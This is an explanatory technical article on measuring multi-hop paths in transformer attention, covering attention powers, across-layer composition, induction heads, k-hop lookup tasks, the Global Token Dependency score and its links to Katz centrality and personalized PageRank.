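# Multi-hop interactions in transformer attention: measuring indirect paths between tokens and judging whether they matter

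## Attention weights, hops and paths between tokens

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or patches of an image) and lets each token draw information from the others through an operation called attention. A token can draw on another directly, or through a third token that has already drawn information from it. Researchers call influence that travels through intermediate tokens a multi-hop interaction, and some have built scores to measure it. One example is Global Token Dependency, from *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often claim that these scores show dependencies that ordinary attention weights miss. Judging that claim requires knowing what an attention weight is and which chains of weights a model actually computes.

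### How a transformer moves information

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

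Each part adds its output to the token's incoming vector rather than replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection. A token's vector at layer 5 is therefore its original embedding plus everything the earlier layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A layer's output stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between deletes it.

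An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel with separate learned weights. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j and divides by the square root of the key's length, which gives a score s(i, j). The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

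A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

Token i's weights are exponentials divided by their sum, so they are positive and sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to token i's residual stream. The weights for all tokens form the head's attention matrix, in which row i lists how much token i reads from each token.

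Models that generate text from left to right also need a causal mask, because otherwise each token could attend to the later tokens the model has to predict. The mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes every weight above the diagonal of the matrix exactly zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always a one followed by zeros.

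The single weight A(i, j) measures direct attention. A hop is one step in which a token reads from another token through attention, and a path is a sequence of hops. One hop can connect any two positions that the mask allows, which Vaswani and colleagues counted as an advantage over recurrent networks, where a signal has to pass through every position in between. Indirect paths are useful because the intermediate token's representation may change before the next token reads it, but a transformer does not need them to cover distance. Elhage and colleagues give the example of reading the subject of the previous clause, where one head could find the previous clause and another could find a clause's subject. They also often see heads that read the previous token but not heads that read two tokens back, and suggest that two one-token hops may already serve that purpose.

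### What the square of an attention matrix adds up

Since every row is a probability distribution, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat one head's attention matrix as a Markov chain: a process that jumps between states at random, with chances that depend only on the current state. Put a marker on token i, and A(i, k) is the chance that it moves to token k. The chance that it sits on token j after two moves is

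A²(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) · A(k, j)

with one term for each token k where the marker could have stopped on the way. This is also the definition of entry (i, j) of the squared matrix. The cube does the same for three moves, and so on.

Here is a made-up head with three tokens and a causal mask, next to its square.

| Reading token | A: token 1 | A: token 2 | A: token 3 | A²: token 1 | A²: token 2 | A²: token 3 |
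|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Token 3 attends directly to token 1 with a weight of 0.10, but the corresponding entry in the squared matrix is 0.54. Most of it, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, comes from the route through token 2. The other 0.12 comes from two routes in which a token attends to itself. Token 3 attending to token 1, which then attends to itself, contributes 0.10, and token 3 attending to itself and then to token 1 contributes 0.02.

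The entry for token 3 and token 2 is also 0.42, but no token lies between them and the mask rules out any detour. The whole amount comes from self-reading, so it hardly counts as "indirect" influence. An analyst can delete the diagonal before squaring, but then the rows no longer sum to one. The mask also means that every move goes backward or stays in place, so a marker on token 1 can never leave. Weight therefore builds up on token 1 at higher powers, and in the cube the weight from token 3 to token 1 has already reached 0.80.

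Lee and colleagues build their score from such powers, adding them up with a discount for longer paths.

### Powers of one head and chains across layers

The moving marker is an analyst's device. During a forward pass (one run of the model over its input), a head applies its attention matrix once, to value vectors computed from the token vectors as they stood when the layer began. When token 3 reads token 2, it gets what token 2 held *before* token 2 read token 1 in that layer. In a one-layer model with the matrix above, token 3 receives token 1's value vector with a weight of 0.10, and the 0.42 by way of token 2 does not correspond to any computation in the model. Erel and colleagues, who put these repeated steps to practical use on images, write that attention "only implements direct influence between tokens". A path traced by applying one head's matrix repeatedly is a within-head path.

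With two layers, real relays become possible. Let X be the table of token vectors, one per row. Let P₁ be the attention matrix of a head in layer 1 and W₁ the product of its value and output weights, with P₂ and W₂ for a head in layer 2. Leaving out the feed-forward parts and normalization, layer 1 turns X into X + P₁XW₁. Layer 2 does the same to that result, and multiplying out gives

X + P₁XW₁ + P₂XW₂ + P₂P₁XW₁W₂

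The first term is the original vector, which the residual connections carry through unchanged. The next two are single hops, one in each layer. The last is an across-layer path, in which information moves in layer 1 and again in layer 2. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved more generally that the output of a network made only of attention layers is a sum over every possible path, where a path either goes through one head of a layer or skips that layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the same structure and call a pair of chained heads a virtual attention head, with P₂P₁ as its attention matrix.

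Squaring a single head's matrix produced a path that the one-layer model did not have, and a second toy example shows that it can also miss a real path. In layer 1, token 2 puts all its weight on token 1, while tokens 1 and 3 attend only to themselves. In layer 2, token 3 puts all its weight on token 2, while tokens 1 and 2 attend only to themselves. Entry (3, 1) of P₂P₁ is then 1, because token 1's information reaches token 3 in two hops. But token 3 gives token 1 no direct weight in either layer, and the same entry is zero in both P₁² and P₂². The order of multiplication also matters. The entry is zero in the reversed product P₁P₂, because token 2 must receive token 1's information before token 3 attends to token 2.

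A model generally cannot compute A² by using the same head twice, even if two successive layers have identical weights. The first layer changes the vectors from which the second computes its queries and keys, so the second layer's attention matrix is usually different.

The product P₂P₁ only partly describes what passes between two tokens, because it leaves out W₁W₂. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use separate parts of it. If the second head's value weights don't read from the part the first head wrote to, W₁W₂ is close to zero and the path carries almost nothing, however large its attention weights. Attention rollout, a common way of multiplying attention matrices across layers, also leaves out W₁W₂.

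An earlier head can also alter a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head reads. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition or K-composition, and use V-composition for the relay in the formula. With Q- or K-composition, the earlier head's influence is already part of P₂, so multiplying attention matrices cannot isolate it. The feed-forward layers add no hops because they process each position separately, but they transform the information nonlinearly, so the sum of paths no longer holds exactly in a full transformer.

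There are also too many paths to inspect one at a time, which makes a summary score appealing. Dong and colleagues count C(L, l) · Hˡ paths of l hops in a network with L layers of H heads each, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l of the L layers. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 144 paths of one hop, 9,504 of two hops, and about 23 trillion of all lengths.

### Attention entropy

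How many of these paths carry real weight depends on how widely each row spreads its attention. The usual measure is attention entropy. For row i it is

H(i) = −Σⱼ A(i, j) ln A(i, j)

where zero weights contribute nothing. Averaging over the rows gives a figure for the whole head, the definition in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023). A one-hot row, with all its weight on a single token, has an entropy of 0. A row that spreads its weight evenly over 128 tokens has an entropy of ln 128, or about 4.85 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Low entropy means concentrated attention, and a one-hot row leaves only one possible next step for any path that reaches it.

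Under a causal mask, row i of the attention matrix can spread its weight over at most i tokens, so its entropy is at most ln i. In a 128-token text, a head that reads all permitted tokens evenly therefore has an average entropy of about 3.88 nats, while the maximum for the last row is ln 128, or about 4.85. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, divides entropy by its maximum to make inputs with 4 and with 35 blocks comparable. With a causal mask, each row needs its own maximum. The same study warns against averaging attention matrices over several inputs before taking the entropy. If a row puts all its weight on one token for one input and on a different token for the next, its entropy is 0 for both inputs, but the entropy of the averaged row is about 0.69 nats.

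A subtler problem comes from attention sinks, tokens (usually the first) that attract a large share of attention whatever their content. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, split a row's entropy exactly in two. If s is the sink's weight and π is the rest of the row, rescaled to sum to one, then

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) · H(π)

where H_b(s) is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else. They compare a row with weights 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 to one with 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005. The first has the lower entropy, 0.23 against 0.70, and looks more concentrated. Remove the sink, and the order flips to 0.69 against 0.008. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting s and H(π) as a pair.

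### Hops between tokens and hops between facts

In research on language models, "multi-hop" also describes reasoning that combines several facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To finish this sentence by reasoning, a model has to combine the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is called the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a k-hop fact as a chain of k relations, each applied to the result of the one before, without reference to token positions.

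The two kinds of hop also don't have to match in practice. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes feed-forward layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. A model can therefore look up a fact without an attention hop at that moment. Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity tends to appear at the word "Imagine" in the early layers. Information then travels to the last word of the prompt, where later layers produce the answer.

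The two kinds of hop line up rather well in the small transformer studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt is an entity followed by two relations. The bridge entity forms at the first relation's position, and attention carries it to the second relation's position. Liu and colleagues report a less neat match in larger pretrained models, where entities from several steps of a chain can be read off at the subject's position alone, and on longer chains the final answer sometimes becomes readable in an earlier layer than the bridge.

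Two attention heads that each attend to the previous token can together carry information about a word two positions forward without using any facts. A high score for indirect attention is therefore not evidence of reasoning, and a model that fails a two-fact question may still have working attention paths.

### A testable question

A score built from indirect paths is useful if it predicts the model's behavior better than direct attention weights do, or improves the prediction when added to them. The behavior must be measured outside the attention matrices. For example, an analyst might replace token j and record how much the model's output at token i changes, then test how well each score predicts the size of that change.

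Within a head, A² is computed entirely from the attention matrix A, so it cannot contain information that A as a whole lacks. At most, entry (i, j) of A² contains information that entry (i, j) of A does not. The comparison should also include simpler summaries of A, such as entropy, because a path score that only tracks how concentrated the attention is does not measure paths.

A within-head score could pass this test even though no standard model computes the walk it describes. Erel and colleagues find that tokens from similar regions of an image tend to attend to one another, and repeated multiplication brings out those clusters. The score could therefore describe the head usefully without showing that information took the route. An across-layer path does exist in the computation, but it is an open question whether it carries information that matters to the output.

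## Choosing test cases in which the multi-step path is known

To test a measure of indirect paths, an analyst needs cases where the correct path is known. Ordinary text rarely provides them, so researchers build small tasks in which the output depends on a fixed chain of tokens. The task determines which tokens matter, but a model can often get the same answer by more than one route, so the analyst has to check which one it learned. The tests below start with one lookup in a two-layer model and end with prompts for full-size language models, where the route is hardest to establish.

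### Induction heads

If a text contains the token A followed by B, and later A again, an attention head called an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models without feed-forward parts. An example of such a text is the five-token sequence S A B C A, where S is a start token that precedes every text.

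In layer 1, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it. Position 3, which holds B, receives information about the preceding A and stores it in a separate part of its residual stream. In layer 2, the induction head computes a query from the last A, at position 5, and computes its keys from the information copied in layer 1. The key at position 3 therefore represents A and matches the query, so position 5 puts nearly all its attention weight on position 3. The value at position 3 comes from B itself, so the head copies B to position 5.

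The induction head's matrix shows only one hop, from the last A to B. The earlier hop that determined this target appears only in the layer 1 head's matrix. This is an example of K-composition. The table shows where the last A's row puts its weight if each head attends to exactly one token. An induction head that finds no match attends to the start token, so B's row in layer 2 puts its weight there.

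| Matrix | Where the last A's row puts its weight |
|---|---|
| P₁, the previous-token head | C |
| P₂, the induction head | B |
| P₂², the induction head's matrix squared | S |
| P₂P₁, the product across layers | the first A |

The prediction depends on the first A. If an analyst replaces it with D, position 3 receives information about D instead, the last A has no match, and the induction head attends to the start token. But only the product across layers connects the last A to the first, as in the earlier two-layer toy example.

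That product is still a little misleading because it describes a relay, in which information about the first A travels through position 3 to the last position. Elhage and colleagues found little relaying in their model. The first A mostly affects where the later head attends, and hardly affects what it copies. An analyst can distinguish these effects by recording both attention matrices, holding them fixed and then replacing the first A. The output would still change if there were a relay, but in a pure induction circuit it should change only when the model recomputes its attention.

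A correct measure should therefore show a strong direct path from the last A to B, and a strong dependence on the first A that disappears when the attention matrices are fixed. Gradient-based scores may miss the first A, as Elhage and colleagues point out. When nearly all of a row's weight is on one token, a tiny change to that token's key barely changes the softmax, so the gradient is close to zero even though replacing the first A would break the match.

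The original evidence is five years old and comes mostly from toy models, but it covers several parts of the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy, even though random tokens offer no word statistics. They also computed eigenvalues for two matrices per head, one that matches the current token with the copied one and one that copies the attended token to the output. In the induction heads, both matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that they map tokens to themselves.

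They measured K-composition from the weights alone, with the score

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK combines the later head's query and key weights, W_OV combines the earlier head's value and output weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The published diagram showed only one significant source, the previous-token head. Chris Olah, one of the authors, later reported that a software bug had hidden other links. In the corrected diagram the previous-token head matters as much as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even the standard example has side paths, so a measure that finds some is not necessarily wrong.

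*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the circuit as a building block and reduces it to two operations. Adjacent-position matching links a token to its predecessor, and same-token matching links two positions that hold information about the same token. Same-token matching works only if the later head's query and key weights undo the transformation that the earlier head applied when it copied the token. Both operations can run at many positions at once, so a few layers can chain many lookups.

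### Lookup over k hops

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned the induction task into such a chain. Start from a token, find its most recent earlier occurrence, and move one position to the right. That is one lookup, and the next one starts from the token found there. If X(i) is the token at position i, then

find¹(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which X(j − 1) = X(i)

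findᵏ(i) = find¹(findᵏ⁻¹(i))

and the answer to the k-hop task is the token at position findᵏ(i). If a lookup finds no earlier occurrence, the answer is a null symbol. A "hop" in the name of this task is a lookup, which does not have to correspond to one hop of attention.

Here is a string that allows four lookups from its last token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
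| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | f | a |

The last a leads to position 8, which comes right after the previous a at position 7. The b at position 8 leads to position 6, the c there leads to position 4, and the d there leads to position 2. The one-hop answer is b and the four-hop answer is e.

A model could spend one layer on each lookup, but Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough (the brackets mean rounding down), with a single head in each. Layer 1 copies the previous token into each position. Layer 2 does the first lookup at every position at once, exactly as an induction head would. Each position now stores a pointer, the number of the position it found, along with the token there. In layer 3, every position attends to the place its pointer indicates and picks up the pointer stored there, so its own pointer now spans two lookups. Layer 4 does the same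 and reaches four, and each further layer doubles the distance. For the last token of the example, this gives:

| Layer | Position 10 attends to | Pointer at position 10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 8 (one lookup, token b) |
| 3 | 8 | 6 (two lookups, token c) |
| 4 | 6 | 2 (four lookups, token e) |

The answer, e, is at position 2. Position 4 reads it in layer 2, position 6 reads it from position 4 in layer 3, and position 10 reads it from position 6 in layer 4. The four lookups thus take three hops of attention, and position 10 never attends to position 2. Unlike the induction circuit, this is a relay, or V-composition. It also involves Q-composition, because position 10 must fetch the pointer in layer 3 before it can attend to position 6 in layer 4.

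A within-head measure could identify the right pair of tokens but the wrong path between them. Let M be the matrix of layer 2, with a one at find¹(i) in every row that has a match. Layer 3 uses M again, and layer 4 attends two lookups back, which is M². Multiplying the three layers gives M² · M · M = M⁴, whose entry (10, 2) is 1. The fourth power of layer 2's matrix alone is also M⁴, so a within-head measure applied to layer 2 would give the same entry, but it would count four hops where the model used three and attribute them to a head that runs once. Direct attention can also mislead in this example. In layer 1, position 10 puts all its weight on the f at position 9, but swapping f for another unused letter would not change the answer, so a correct measure should rank e far above f.

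To see whether training produces anything like this, Sanford and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture and 2 to 6 layers. Those with 4 heads per layer and vectors of length 128 had between 413,440 and 1,206,528 parameters. Each input was a number k from 0 to 16 followed by 99 random letters from an alphabet of four. They trained each model on 100,000 batches of 32 fresh inputs. The whole project ran on a laptop, so an analyst can easily reproduce the test case.

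| Layers | Largest k with small error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 |

The two-layer model had at least 10% error on every task needing more than one lookup, while the three-layer model stayed below 1% for one and two lookups. The four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong at 16 lookups (k = 16). Doubling both the vector length and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer. The theorem's formula allows slightly more lookups than the models learned, such as three with three layers, but the number they learned still clearly doubles with each added layer.

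The attention patterns also mostly fit the construction. In the six-layer model, on a 16-hop input, the heads that Sanford and colleagues plotted gave nearly all their weight to single tokens. One head in layer 1 attended to the previous token, and one in layer 2 attended to find¹. In layers 3 to 6, heads attended 1, 2, 3 and 8 lookups back, instead of the construction's 1, 2, 4 and 8. Averages over ten inputs also showed lookup distances growing with depth. The four-layer model that failed at k = 16 had a clear find¹ head in layer 2, but no head in its deeper layers strongly matched any lookup distance. These are correlations between attention and the expected targets, so they make the doubling route likely but don't prove that the answer depends on it.

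The learned route can also change with the training data. A six-layer model trained on only 1,000 strings did much better on three lookups than a four-layer one, apparently by doing one lookup in each of layers 4, 5 and 6 without doubling. A measurement showing three separate steps would be correct for that model but not for one that doubles, even on the same task.

### Whether k-hop lookup requires depth

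The construction shows that depth of order log k is enough. The claim that small models also *need* this depth rests on an unproved conjecture about massively parallel computation, in which many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, exchange messages in rounds. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. They then encode a graph as a string on which a k-hop lookup reveals whether the graph is one cycle of k nodes or two cycles of k/2 nodes each. A shallow transformer that solved the task would therefore let the machines tell the two graphs apart in few rounds. This is impossible if the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture is true, because the number of rounds must then grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the graph's size.

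The conjecture was still open in December 2025, when *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* appeared. That paper also explains why a proof is hard to get. Showing that even one problem solvable in polynomial time needs more than a constant number of rounds would separate the complexity classes P and NC¹ (problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve). A later revision of Tian and colleagues' paper, formatted for a 2027 conference, still describes the depth bound as conditional.

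Whether the conjecture is true matters little for testing a path measure, because the construction and the trained models remain valid test cases either way. If it were false, we could no longer infer that a small model which solves k-hop lookup must have used about log k layers to do it. That inference is weak for the trained models anyway, since the bound concerns growth as strings get longer and assumes that the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than k. With vectors of length 128 and strings of 100 tokens, a model may solve part of the task in other ways, as Sanford and colleagues acknowledge.

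### Two-key lookup prompts

Pretrained language models have not learned the k-hop rule as a task, so a test for them has to state the rule in words. In a two-key lookup, a key leads to a word, and the word serves as a second key that leads to a letter. The abstract form, which Tian and colleagues use, is "a b … b c … a" with the answer c. A template for ordinary language models could look like this:

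> Each key names a word, and each word names a letter. [key 1] = [word 1]. [key 2] = [word 2]. [word 1] = [letter 1]. [word 2] = [letter 2]. The letter for [key 1] is

A filled-in prompt might read "red = lamp. blue = river. lamp = Q. river = M. The letter for red is", and the answer is Q. The keys and words should be unrelated single tokens, so general knowledge doesn't reveal the links. The model should also answer immediately, because if it writes "lamp" first, the intermediate step is in the text and the model only needs one lookup at a time.

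A correct measure should connect the final position to Q, to both occurrences of "lamp" and to the first "red", and much less to the facts about blue. The best control is to swap the links, giving "red = river. blue = lamp." This changes the answer to M but leaves the question and both letters in the same positions. A score that follows the path should now favor M, while one that mainly reflects position or weight on an attention sink will hardly change. Asking for the letter of "lamp" directly gives a one-lookup control, in which the dependence on the first fact should mostly disappear. The analyst should only keep prompts that the model answers correctly in each version, because the path is not known when the answer is wrong.

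The order of the facts also matters, because the causal mask blocks some routes. In the template, "lamp = Q" comes after "red = lamp", so the "lamp" in the first fact cannot attend to Q. The first fact can still affect where later positions attend, as in an induction circuit. If "lamp = Q" comes first, the "lamp" in "red = lamp" can attend to Q in one layer and relay it to the final position in the next. Running both orders helps to separate measures that detect only relays from measures that also detect influence on where a head attends. The separation isn't perfect, since a punctuation mark after Q could also relay Q.

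Tian and colleagues calculated how much order can matter for models that use only their two matching operations. In these models, L layers can follow at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps of a chain in any order, and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in a favorable one. Two layers can follow exactly one step, so a two-key lookup needs three layers under these rules. Three layers can follow three steps in any order and four in some orders.

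Whether the model can complete the fourth step by layer 3 depends on where the third fact appears. In layer 1, the second token of each fact picks up the first token. In layer 2, a position can collect earlier facts that share a token with its own. The third fact shares tokens with the second and the fourth, so if it comes after both, its position can hold steps two to four by the end of layer 2. The final position has completed step one by then, and in layer 3 it can read the other three steps at once. If the third fact comes before either of the other two, no position holds all three facts by the end of layer 2.

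They then trained a three-layer model on shuffled facts and tested it on pairs that had not appeared in training. It solved all of the three-step chains, 46.1% of the four-step chains and 25.1% of the five-step chains. On four-step chains, accuracy was about 90% when the third fact came after the other two and about 20% otherwise. The third fact comes after the other two in a third of random shuffles, so these rates would average about 43%. Four-step chains are therefore a useful test for a path measure, because the order of the facts determines whether they form a complete path.

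Nobody has worked out the route in advance for a large pretrained model given the prompt in words. Such a model has far more than three layers, with many heads in each, and may combine several routes. The analyst can still use the swapped links to identify which tokens should matter. Factual two-hop questions are less helpful because the model supplies the links from its weights rather than finding them in the prompt.

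### From built tasks to ordinary text

The trained models leave little doubt that transformers can learn interactions that run through several tokens, including chains much longer than their number of layers. But the tasks rewarded only such interactions, so the results can't show how often ordinary text requires them.

Elhage and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much relays of each length contribute to the predictions of their two-layer language model. They ran the model once and recorded every attention matrix. They then ran it again with those matrices fixed, saving each head's output and removing it from the residual stream. In each later run, they inserted the outputs saved from the previous run, which let information pass through one more head. The change in prediction error between runs gave the contribution of relays of each length. Relays through two heads, called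 virtual attention heads, made only a small difference.

They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because deeper models have many more of them. They also reported that large models contain many induction heads, which depend on an earlier head through their keys. If that balance holds in current models, a measure that counts only relays could be correctly low for ordinary text and still miss most of the multi-step influence there.

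## Measuring indirect paths within one head: discounted sums of attention powers

Elhage and colleagues had to run their model several times to separate relays by length. A score built from the powers of one head's attention matrix takes much less computation, because an analyst can calculate it from a matrix recorded in a single run. The drawback is that it measures paths within one head, which the model never computes.

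### Global Token Dependency and indirect entropy

Lee and colleagues calculate their score separately for every head in every layer. They first add up the powers of the attention matrix A, from the square to the K-th power, with a discount for length:

G = Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ · Aᵗ, for t from 2 to K

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and K is the largest number of hops counted. A direct hop would have a weight of β⁰ = 1, so a two-hop path is multiplied by β, and each further hop costs another factor of β. Entry G(i, j) is the discounted weight of all paths of two to K hops from token i to token j. The Global Token Dependency (GTD) then compares the size of G with the size of A:

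GTD = ‖G‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖G‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries. Lee and colleagues use β = 0.9 and K = 4, which gives the second, third and fourth powers weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. They interpret a very low GTD as a sign that attention has collapsed onto a few tokens, and a very high one as a possible sign of noisy or diffuse attention.

Each row of every power of A sums to one, so with these settings every row of G sums to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. If GTD compared plain sums instead of squares, every attention matrix would get the same score, 2.439/3.439, or about 0.71. Squaring gives large entries more influence, so once β and K are fixed, the score depends only on how concentrated the entries of G are compared with those of A.

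Lee and colleagues also define an indirect entropy, which describes how widely the indirect paths spread. They divide each row of G by its sum to get a matrix G̃, and average the entropy of its rows:

H_ind = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ G̃(i, j) ln G̃(i, j)

where n is the number of tokens. A low value means that the indirect paths from each token mostly end at a few tokens.

### A three-token example

This made-up head has three tokens and a causal mask. The last column uses β = 0.9 and K = 3, so G = 0.9A² + 0.81A³.

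| Reading token | Row of A | Row of A² | Row of A³ | Row of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.710, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.96, 0.04, 0 | 0.992, 0.008, 0 | 1.668, 0.042, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.936, 0.063, 0.001 | 1.406, 0.294, 0.010 |

The direct attention weight from token 3 to token 1 is zero in this example, though a real softmax would make it slightly positive. In the square of the attention matrix, the same entry is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, all of it from the path through token 2. The entry rises to 0.936 in the cube, and in G it is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.81 × 0.936 = 1.406.

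The squares of A's entries add up to 1 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 2.50. The squares of G's entries add up to 2.92, 2.78 and 2.06 for its three rows, for a total of 7.77. GTD is therefore 7.77/10.27, or about 0.76. The indirect entropy is 0.20 nats, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary attention entropy. Token 2's row becomes more concentrated, with its entropy falling from 0.50 to 0.12 nats, while token 3's row becomes less concentrated, with its entropy rising from 0.33 to 0.49.

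The score of 0.76 overstates the indirect attention in this example, because only one pair, tokens 3 and 1, has a token in between. That pair contributes 25% of ‖G‖². Row 1 contributes 38%, although the mask fixes it at (1, 0, 0) regardless of what the model has learned. Another 36% comes from token 2 attending to token 1, where the extra hops are only tokens attending to themselves.

Row 1 alone would score 2.92/3.92, or 0.745, nearly the same as the whole matrix. Its share of ‖G‖² shrinks in longer texts but never falls below 1/n, because no row of G can have a larger sum of squares than row 1. Leaving row 1 out of both A and G doesn't help much here. GTD only moves from 0.757 to 0.764, because row 2 is almost as concentrated on token 1. Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments on BERT-style models, which have no causal mask, so no row is fixed in this way.

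### Paths of unlimited length

An analyst can also drop the limit K and count paths of any length, as long as β is below one. The t-th power adds βᵗ⁻¹ to each row's sum, so the powers from t = 2 onward add a total of β/(1 − β), which is 9 when β = 0.9. Without the discount, every power would add 1 to each row's sum, and the total would grow without limit.

The closed form comes from the same trick as for an ordinary geometric series. Let I be the identity matrix, and let

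N = I + βA + β²A² + β³A³ + …

Multiplying N by βA moves every term one place along, so βA · N is the same series without its first term, N − I. Rearranging gives (I − βA) · N = I, and therefore

N = (I − βA)⁻¹

Benzi and Klymko (2013), in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*, call this a Neumann series and give the general condition for it to converge, which is that β must be smaller than one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An attention matrix has a largest eigenvalue of exactly one because its rows sum to one, so any β below one will do. To get the unlimited version of G, subtract the terms for zero hops and one hop and divide by β:

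G∞ = (1/β) · [(I − βA)⁻¹ − I − βA]

In the example, with β = 0.9, the third row of the inverse is (7.82, 1.09, 1.10), and the G∞ entry for tokens 3 and 1 is 8.68. With K = 4, that entry is only 2.13. Stopping at K leaves out a share βᴷ⁻¹ of each row's total. This share is 73% with the settings of Lee and colleagues, so their G is far from the unlimited sum. With β = 0.5 and K = 4, it would be only 12.5%.

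The inverse is also practical to compute. An analyst who only needs the paths from one token can solve a single system of linear equations without calculating powers. Under a causal mask, the system is triangular, so it can be solved by substitution.

### Katz centrality and personalized PageRank

The discounted sum is much older than transformers. Katz (1953), in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, wanted to measure a person's standing in a group by who chooses them as well as by how many do. Each member answers a question such as "Which people in this group really know what is going on?" The answers form a matrix C, with a one where person i chose person j. Its powers count chains of choices. Katz assumed that each link works with probability a, independently of the others, so a chain of k links works with probability aᵏ. Adding everything up gives

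aC + a²C² + a³C³ + … = (I − aC)⁻¹ − I

and the sum of column j, now known as Katz centrality, measures the status of person j. In Katz's example of six people, one person was chosen by only two others, but those two were the most popular in the group. With a = 1/2, that person's index rose from 0.40 to 0.47, the highest of all. Two people whose only support came from each other dropped from 0.20 to 0.04.

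For an attention head, the column sums measure how much weight reaches each token by paths of all lengths, including the direct hops that G leaves out. Benzi and Klymko also describe a version with row sums, but it can't distinguish tokens in attention because every row of (I − βA)⁻¹ sums to 1/(1 − β). The discount also plays a slightly different role. Katz's matrix contains only zeros and ones, so only the factor a weakens longer chains. An attention path already loses weight at each hop because its weights are multiplied together, but the number of paths grows with length, and the total weight per row stays at one for every length. Multiplying by β at each hop makes that total shrink as paths get longer.

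PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, follows an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random. In the personalized version, the surfer also jumps back to a preferred page with probability c at every step. Jeh and Widom (2003), in *Scaling Personalized Web Search*, write the resulting long-run distribution v as

v = (1 − c)Mv + cu

where M contains the link probabilities and u describes the preferred pages. They prove that the score of page q, for a surfer who always returns to page p, is a sum over every route from p to q. Each route counts with its probability times c(1 − c)ˡ, where l is its number of links. The routes may visit the same page repeatedly. Graph theorists call such routes walks and reserve "path" for routes without repeats, so the within-head paths in a power of A are, strictly speaking, walks.

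If we replace pages with tokens, links with attention weights and c with 1 − β, the score of token j for a surfer who returns to token i is

PPR(i, j) = (1 − β) Σₜ βᵗ · Aᵗ(i, j), for t from 0 upward

This is entry (i, j) of (1 − β)(I − βA)⁻¹. The factor 1 − β makes each row sum to one. For token 3 in the example, with β = 0.9, the scores are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. The last score includes 0.10 from the zero-hop term, in which the surfer hasn't moved yet. Personalized PageRank therefore counts the starting token and direct attention along with indirect paths, so an analyst who wants only indirect paths has to subtract the first two terms of the sum.

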